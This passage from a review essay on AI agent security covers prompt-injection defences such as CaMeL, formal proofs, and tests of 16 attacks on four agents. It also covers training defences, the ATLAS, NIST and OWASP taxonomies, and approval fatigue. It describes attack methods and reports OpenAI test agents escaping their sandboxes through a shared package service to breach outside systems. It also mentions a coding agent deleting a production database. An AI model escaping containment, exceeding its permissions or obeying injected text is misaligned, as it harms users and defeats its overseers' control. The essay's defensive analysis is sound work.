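| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, though a hostile request can pick a different action |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Change what goes into a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a wrong answer about its own document |
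| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the untrusted text | Corrupt the values that model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Corrupt values, within whatever policy applies |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the earlier steps, such as a database query |

If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, plan-then-execute prevents a hostile calendar entry from adding a recipient, but the entry can still rewrite the whole email. Map-reduce allows much less manipulation, but it suits only tasks that divide into small questions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current kinds of language model, so they recommend building agents that do less. They match three of the patterns to an email and calendar assistant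 but only one, the dual LLM, to a software engineering agent.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used a proof assistant to establish what some of these designs guarantee. Dongol compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor but a model that never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker can learn from it only what they could also learn from the imaginary one. Dongol uses this relative standard because a strict rule that nothing an outsider receives may depend on private data would forbid useful work.

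Suppose a user lets an assistant send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker who uses an injection to obtain the calendar learns nothing they couldn't have learned by requesting a meeting, but it is a leak if they also obtain a password reset code.

Dongol proved that an agent with a fixed plan is relatively secure if, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. The proof covers any way the model might obey an injection, provided that each injection triggers a single call, that its timing does not depend on secrets, and that the attacker sees messages but not exactly when each step happens. Withdrawing the tools even one step later leaves the agent open to attack. Permanent withdrawal also prevents the assistant from replying to an email it has read.

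Asking the user for approval avoids this drawback, but if the user approves only "sending a reply", an attacker can use an injection to send something else. Approving the exact text prevents that, although an attacker who can time the reply may still learn whether a secret matches that text.

These results cover only leaks, so they do not apply to the false invoice. A monitor that blocks every action would also count as secure. The proofs do not cover agents whose model chooses each step as it goes, because these agents have no fixed plan to compare with.

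### Four agents and sixteen attacks

Some popular agents lack much simpler protections. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four open-source agents that run on a user's machine. OpenClaw is a general assistant with access to files, a shell and online accounts. IronClaw is a version rewritten for security, Nanobot is a deliberately small one, and NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a container.

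The researchers tried 16 attacks, each aimed at a protection that operating systems normally provide. Some came from a malicious "skill", an add-on for the agent, and others from a person allowed to chat with it. Each test began from a fresh copy of the machine, and a monitor in the operating system recorded what the agent did. An attack counted as successful if it worked within three tries.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
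|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | 7 | 8 | 1 |

All four agents let one user extract data from another user's session, which ordinary operating systems have long prevented. All four also sent messages to people they had no permission to contact. Sandboxes worked well where they covered an attack's whole route. Nanobot's sandbox blocked all five attacks on it, but the researchers had to turn it on first. NemoClaw's blocked four of the five, and a small mistake let the attacker extract the agent's hidden instructions.

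The attackers in this study began with more access than a stranger who sends an email. Most tests also used one open-weight model, Qwen 3.5, which generally complied. When Pirch and colleagues repeated the IronClaw attacks with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5, most still worked, some after rewording, though one failed with GPT-5.5. The study is therefore much better evidence of how little the surrounding software stops when a model complies with an attack than of how often a model would comply.

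### The case for training the model

Designs like CaMeL need a plan made in advance, tools with clear functions, and someone to write policies. A model trained to resist injections requires none of these from the developer who uses it. Such training can also protect against the false invoice, because a quarantined model that ignores the planted instruction will write a more accurate summary.

The best-known approach is the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2024. It ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above any text that arrives through a tool. The model's developer trains it on examples in which these sources conflict and rewards it for following the higher-ranked one.

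Training of this general kind can work well. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) trained a small Llama model to follow its developer's instructions more closely. On AgentDojo's easiest tasks, the attack success rate fell from 4.2% to 0.9%, and to zero after a further round of training. The model also completed slightly more tasks under attack than it had before. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence. In the shell experiments of *INFUSE*, the only added defence that measurably helped was one built into the model.

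The objection to training is that it lowers the risk without setting a limit on it. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, on more open-ended tasks than AgentDojo's. Attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo, and nobody knows how high the rate would go with the best possible attack. The rebuilt email assistant, by contrast, cannot send out the salary file when asked for a summary, however badly the quarantined model behaves, as long as the plan is right and the interpreter works.

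Florian Tramèr, who helped to develop CaMeL, said in Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* that models had become quite a bit better at telling instructions from data but were "still very, very far from being reliable". He said this before the release of Opus 5 and the other models of late 2026, which are much harder to hijack. His judgement may now be too harsh about typical performance, but a lower measured rate of hijacking still doesn't guarantee a limit on how often attacks could succeed.

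It makes sense to use both robust models and system-level defences, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects only to relying on robust models alone. As with any layered defence, an attacker may still find a single attack that beats both.

Containment, too, works only under certain conditions. During internal tests at OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards turned off, agents ran in separate sandboxes with restricted network access but shared a service for downloading software packages. No outside attacker directed the agents, but they used this service to communicate with each other and reach the internet. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

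The paper argues that the sandbox failed because its builders had not fully applied the principles. For example, the package service could make requests on the agents' behalf without adequate checks. The diagnosis is fair, but like the paper's analysis of the eleven attacks, it relies on hindsight. The incident is better evidence that complete mediation is hard to achieve around a capable model, especially when the boundary includes large, general-purpose services.

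### Turning a request into a policy

A reference monitor needs exact rules, but users give vague instructions. After the agent has commented on GitLab issue 745, the user might ask it to summarise the issue. The agent now needs different permissions, and it may already have read comments from strangers. Christodorescu and colleagues note that clearing the agent's memory and deriving a new policy would be safe but would lose useful context.

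Rules such as "do not share sensitive data" are even harder, because somebody has to define "sensitive". Developers often ask a model to translate the user's words into formal rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes judging the translation by whether the request and the rules permit exactly the same actions. Nobody can check this completely, because the request is ambiguous. The paper suggests restricting the language of the rules, and perhaps of the requests, until the check is reliable enough to be useful.

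Vague requests also make attacks easier. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much each request left to outside content. A request to change an address to one given in the prompt leaves nothing open. A request to pay the bill in a certain file leaves the amount and recipient open, and a request to do everything on an online to-do list leaves even the actions open. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the actions were open, compared with 43.3% and 63.9% in the other two groups.

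The PIGuard filter stopped every standard attack. But it let through 17.3% of the improved attacks on fully specified tasks and 54.2% on tasks with open actions, where an injection can look like part of the task.

Three defences that restrict the agent's actions or track where data came from kept the rate at or below 11% for every kind of task. Two of them did so partly by often limiting the agent to reading when the request was vague. An agent that can only read a to-do list is safe from most injections, but it can't carry out the tasks on the list.

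### Instructions the agent has to follow

A plan written before the agent reads the to-do list can't contain tasks that appear only there. Web browsers have a similar problem because a page may need to load programs from other sites, so they limit what those programs can reach. An agent could likewise follow new instructions with reduced permissions.

An agent could also use endorsement, the security term for deciding to trust particular outside data for a particular purpose. For example, it might follow instructions for using a service if the service's owner has signed them. The signature would establish who wrote the instructions, but not that they are safe.

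Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking have an even harder time planning ahead. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan covering everything it expected might appear. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that did not run. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

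It also remained vulnerable to what the researchers call branch steering. If the plan is to dismiss any cookie notice, an attacker can put a fake notice in an advertisement, and the agent will click through to the attacker's site without departing from its plan. Policies are hard to write here because the same "click" might log in, delete a file or buy something.

### Labels that spread or disappear

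Information flow control works best when a system can tell which inputs affected an output. A language model mixes everything it reads, so the safe assumption is that every input affected the output. If a summary draws on a confidential message from the personnel department and an advertisement from a stranger, it must be labeled both confidential and untrusted. The assistant then can't forward the summary to most colleagues or safely act on it. After a few such steps, nearly everything carries every label, and the labels stop being useful.

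*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests estimating how much each input mattered, for instance by removing it and seeing how the agent's actions change, or by studying the model's internals. Such estimates would allow finer labels, but an attacker might find inputs for which the estimates are wrong.

Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no additional policies. A user asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants, and the database of applicants contained an injection. The coordinating agent never exposed its privileged model to that text, but it pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

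Every agent had followed its own rules. The researchers then sent instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the attack success rate in their benchmark fell from 0.2% to 0.0%. The change made the agents less useful, though the loss tended to be smaller with more capable models.

### A trusted base that is sometimes wrong

If another model wrote the policy or judged each action to get around all these problems, the trusted computing base would be probabilistic, because part of it would sometimes make the wrong decision. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to building memory protection on a processor that usually, but not always, prevents data from being run as a program. Unlike encryption, a model that judges actions is not protected by a hard mathematical problem, and an attacker can search for the cases it gets wrong.

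Christodorescu and colleagues suggest checking such a model's decisions against reliable outside facts. SkillFence, for example, uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to correct a voice assistant when it misunderstands which service the person wants. This approach works only when a suitable record exists.

CaMeL has a probabilistic part too, because its privileged model may misread a request and write a program that emails the wrong colleague. But this model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, so a stranger's email can't cause the mistake. A company can measure how often such errors happen and treat them as an ordinary reliability problem. However, a stranger's text can cause errors if the user pastes it into the request, since CaMeL treats everything in the request as trusted.

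## How far have standards and practice brought the fields together?

A company that wants an agent like CaMeL needs people who understand language models and people who can write access policies. The two groups have often used the same terms differently. MITRE, NIST and the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) now publish vocabularies meant for both. OWASP is a non-profit best known for its list of the ten most serious web application risks.

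### Three vocabularies

MITRE's ATLAS is a catalogue of how attackers target AI systems, modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's larger catalogue of what intruders do in conventional networks. Both sort attacks into tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each step, such as stealing data, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. MITRE's *October 2021* (2021), an early set of release notes, counts 16 tactics, 14 of them imported from ATT&CK. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data for July 2026, also has 16, and 14 have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for instance by training a substitute model. Security practitioners therefore supplied most of the structure, and adversarial machine learning supplied many of the techniques.

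ATLAS also labels each technique by where it has been shown to work. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked against a realistic system, and a "realized" one has appeared in a real attack. Leaking data through the address of an image, as in the attacks on Superhuman and Copilot, counts as demonstrated. Gilmer and colleagues asked in 2018 whether anyone would really attack a system this way, and these labels help answer that question.

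The ATLAS catalogue has grown from 30 techniques in 2021 to 84 in November 2025, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. Many of the newer techniques concern agents, and the security company Zenity helped to supply them. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 organisations for contributing through a project that began in 2024. The list includes five banks but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. ATLAS therefore draws more heavily on organisations that have to defend AI systems than on those that train the leading models.

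NIST's taxonomy is closer to adversarial machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, much as Biggio and Roli did. The 2025 edition gives each type of attack an identifier so that other standards and testing tools can refer to it. The taxonomy leaves out failures that involve no attacker, and it deliberately does not advise organisations on how much risk to accept. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that securing AI will mean combining defences from adversarial machine learning with established practice in software security, but they leave others to do much of the work of relating the two. NIST's page for the taxonomy lists corrections from April and June 2025 but no 2026 revision.

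OWASP writes for developers who need to know what to fix first. The top three risks on its 2026 list for language model applications are prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, and "excessive agency", or giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the rest as supply chain risks, poisoning, unbounded consumption of resources, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in the databases that models search, and improper handling of output. The list combines poisoning, which comes from adversarial machine learning, with supply chains and output handling, which are familiar subjects in software security.

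OWASP (2025) released a separate list for agents in December 2025, with input from more than 100 contributors. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* explains the list's principle of "least agency", that an agent should get only as much autonomy as its task requires. This extends Saltzer and Schroeder's least privilege from what a program may access to what it may decide by itself.

### One injection, classified three times

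The stranger's email to the assistant, with its instruction to forward the salary file, has a place in each vocabulary.

| Part of the attack | ATLAS | NIST | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger's instruction reaches the model | LLM Prompt Injection, indirect form (AML.T0051) | Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) | Prompt injection; on the agent list, Agent Goal Hijack |
| The assistant uses its access to files and mail | AI Agent Tool Invocation | Compromising connected resources (NISTAML.039) | Excessive agency |
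| The file reaches the stranger | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Privacy compromise | Sensitive information disclosure |

All three list the first step as the same attack, so a researcher and an engineer can at least tell that they are discussing the same thing. Otherwise, the vocabularies serve different purposes. ATLAS describes an attack as a sequence of moves, which helps a security team decide where to watch for an intruder. After attacks on the OpenClaw agent, for example, MITRE (2026) mapped the attackers' moves to find the techniques they depended on most. NIST classifies attacks by what they achieve. The same type of injection would violate integrity if it made the assistant give a false summary, and availability if it stopped the assistant working. Of the three, only OWASP lists the assistant's unnecessary permissions as a risk in themselves.

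The difference matters more if nobody attacked the assistant. Suppose it sends the salary file to a customer whose name resembles a colleague's. NIST's taxonomy excludes this error, and MITRE's ATLAS doesn't cover it because there is no adversary. OWASP's "excessive agency" category still applies, because it covers damage from unexpected or ambiguous output, not only manipulated output. An organisation that records incidents only in NIST's or MITRE's terms could therefore miss a loss that the same change in permissions would have prevented.

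OWASP (2026) has tried to connect the systems by adding more references from its list to ATLAS, CWE and NIST's work. These references help people find related advice, but they do not make the categories equivalent, as the misdirected salary file shows.

### A ranking that the incidents do not support

For its 2026 list, OWASP combined its members' judgement with a large set of incidents for the first time. Cyber Security News reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Practitioners' votes counted for about 75% of the ranking and the incidents for about 25%.

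Prompt injection ranked first, as in the two earlier editions, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Votes can easily outweigh recorded incidents under these weights. If OWASP scored votes and incidents from 0 to 1, a risk with the highest vote and no incidents would get 0.75. A risk with the most incidents would need a vote above 0.67 to overtake it.

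OWASP says teams work hard to stop injections, so few successful ones reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if criminals seldom used injections, which is closer to what searches of the open web have found. Classification may also lower the count, because someone who learns that an assistant leaked a file can record a disclosure without finding the email containing the injection that caused it.

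The vote is still useful as evidence of what practitioners worry about, since incidents are a poor guide to new attacks. The vote is weaker evidence of which risk causes the most harm, but OWASP's practical advice doesn't depend on knowing that. OWASP tells developers to assume that an injection will eventually succeed and to limit what the model can then do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes the same position.

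Governments have moved more slowly on agents. NIST's taxonomy covers their security in two paragraphs and describes the research as in its early stages. In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting its standard catalogue of security controls to AI, including single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026 it asked the public how to secure agents. The taxonomy is voluntary, but US federal agencies already have to follow the underlying catalogue, so the adapted controls could have more force.

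### Meeting places and careers

Researchers from the two fields have had a regular meeting place since 2008, when the AISec workshop began alongside the security conference ACM CCS. Carlini and Wagner presented their attacks on ten detectors at the workshop in 2017, and Greshake and colleagues presented indirect prompt injection there in 2023. That year the IEEE started a full conference, Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). Apruzzese and colleagues published their criticism of gradient-based threat models at the first SaTML, and *LLMail-Inject* was a competition at the 2025 conference.

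These venues are mainly for people who write papers. In July 2022, CSET and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center held a workshop with a wider group, including security staff, academic researchers, lawyers and officials. A majority of participants agreed that adversarial machine learning researchers and security practitioners should work together more closely. They also recommended experiments in extending existing security processes to AI, as Spring and colleagues had tried with CVE.

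Some of the people involved have since moved between institutions. Jonathan Spring, who had analysed vulnerabilities at CERT/CC, joined CISA. Mikel Rodriguez, who had directed MITRE's AI centre, went to work on securing AI systems at DeepMind. The 2025 NIST taxonomy has six authors, who came from NIST's computer security division, the American and British government AI institutes, Northeastern University and Cisco. These examples show that careers can span both fields, but not how common that is.

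AI companies also have security teams that use the older field's methods. In *Attack Navigator*, Anthropic's threat intelligence team studied accounts linked to misuse and matched 13,873 actions to 482 techniques in ATT&CK. The actions covered all 14 tactics then in the catalogue. But the team was classifying how people used AI to attack others, which is a different problem from attacks on the model.

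### From common terms to products

It is much harder to tell whether any of this has changed the products. OWASP reports more than 10,000 downloads of its 2026 list in two days and over 30,000 LinkedIn members for its project. Neither figure shows whether developers changed their products, for example by removing a permission. OWASP (2025) also says that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft refer to its work on agent threats or build it into their products. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, from the finance industry group FINOS, links OWASP's categories to the group's own framework for governing AI. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, is more cautious in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026). It finds a shared vocabulary useful for threat modelling, but in April 2026 it placed ATLAS in its "Assess" category, for things worth exploring.

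Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, compared 59 research papers, 21 agent products and 26 security add-ons, using information available in April 2026. They sorted the defences into five categories, all of which involve the user in some way.

| Defence | Papers | Products | Add-ons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope limits, such as which folders the agent may open | 4 | 16 | 6 |
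| Approval of actions while the agent runs | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| Written policies | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| Labels showing which data or tools to trust | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks of each action against the user's inferred intent | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers favour defences nobody deploys and neglect the ones that companies use. The table supports only part of this, because written policies are the subject of the most papers and are also common in products. The clearer difference is in how the policies work. Most of those in papers rely on ordinary software to enforce exact rules, while five of the 14 in products are plain-language instructions that the model is supposed to follow. Wang and colleagues compare relying on such instructions to asking the agent to promise to behave.

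The 14 policy "products" are 14 policy mechanisms from 11 products, because Claude Code appears three times and the coding tool Cursor twice. Counting each product once lowers the share with written policies from 67% to 52%. Two researchers independently coded a random 20% of the papers and products and settled their differences. One then coded the rest, and the other spot-checked the work. They don't report how often they agreed, which would have been useful because the categories overlap so much.

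### Are the zeros real?

Wang and colleagues relied on public documents, so they could have missed defences that companies keep private. Their result also depends on how they defined trust labelling. They left out Salesforce's agent platform, which labels data internally, because users never see the labels. But they included CaMeL among the eight papers, even though its interpreter attaches most labels without asking the user. If a company had built CaMeL into a product and hidden the labels, that product might therefore still not have counted. The finding is better read as showing that none of the products let users set or see trust labels. CaMeL was also only about a year old, so some of the gap may be the usual delay between a paper and a product.

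The count of zero for checks against the user's intent was probably already out of date. In December 2025 Google described such a check for the agent in its Chrome browser, a product that Wang and colleagues don't name. A separate model receives a description of each proposed action, but not the web page that may have prompted it, and can veto actions that don't serve the user's goal. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced an automatic mode for Claude Code, a product they did examine, in which a classifier reviews actions before they run and blocks those that go beyond what the user asked for.

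These releases weaken the claim that companies had rejected the idea, though two examples don't show that it is standard practice. They also show research and products converging, since both companies adopted a kind of defence that Wang and colleagues had found only in papers.

### Approval fatigue

Wang and colleagues use the apparent zeros to argue that people have to remain involved in an agent's security. Their best argument is that a request can leave out information the agent needs. If a user says "fix this bug", no model can know for certain whether the user would mind it changing the production database. They also point out that an attacker who can fool the agent may be able to fool a second model that checks it. A rule that limits the agent to one folder avoids both problems, since ordinary software can enforce it without guessing.

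The argument from industry practice is weaker. Companies may rely on user approval because it works, but an approval prompt is also cheap to build and shifts responsibility to the user. Fifteen products ask for approval, but that doesn't show how often their users make the right decision.

Wang and colleagues accept that the present arrangement works badly. They say a request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts in Claude Code. A user who has approved many harmless commands may stop reading the prompts, a problem known as approval fatigue. If a developer sees 50 prompts a day and one in 1,000 is malicious, the developer will have to notice a malicious prompt about every 20 working days, after roughly a thousand harmless ones.

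There is still little evidence of fatigue among users of agents. Wang and colleagues did no user study. They compare agents with web browsers, where they say people click through more than 90% of warnings about insecure connections, but the study they cite is about security analysts' alarms. A large 2013 study of browser warnings by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found that people ignored 70% of insecure-connection warnings in Chrome but only 33% in Firefox. They ignored fewer than a quarter of malware and phishing warnings. People evidently do respond to some warnings, and the design of the warning seems to matter a great deal.

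Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. This rate is consistent with fatigue, but most of the actions may have deserved approval. A more useful figure would be the share of malicious actions that users reject.

Products reduce the number of prompts in several ways, each with a cost:

- *Always allow.* The user approves a type of action permanently. Each click widens the agent's permissions, and people seldom narrow them again.
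- *A sandbox.* The agent acts freely within limits and asks only when it wants to cross them. Anthropic says this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, which would reduce the developer's 50 a day to 8. It protects the user only if the limits are right. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to limits that were too broad.
- *Approval of a plan.* The user makes one decision about the whole task, but sees less of what each step will do.
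- *Full automatic approval.* The agent never asks, so only its other defences remain.

Researchers have proposed asking users to approve only risky actions. In one test, a system called RTBAS stopped all the targeted attacks and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%, but Wang and colleagues found no product that had adopted it. Another system predicted users' decisions with 85% accuracy, which could spare them many prompts. But a model trained on the choices of tired users may learn to approve actions they should have refused.
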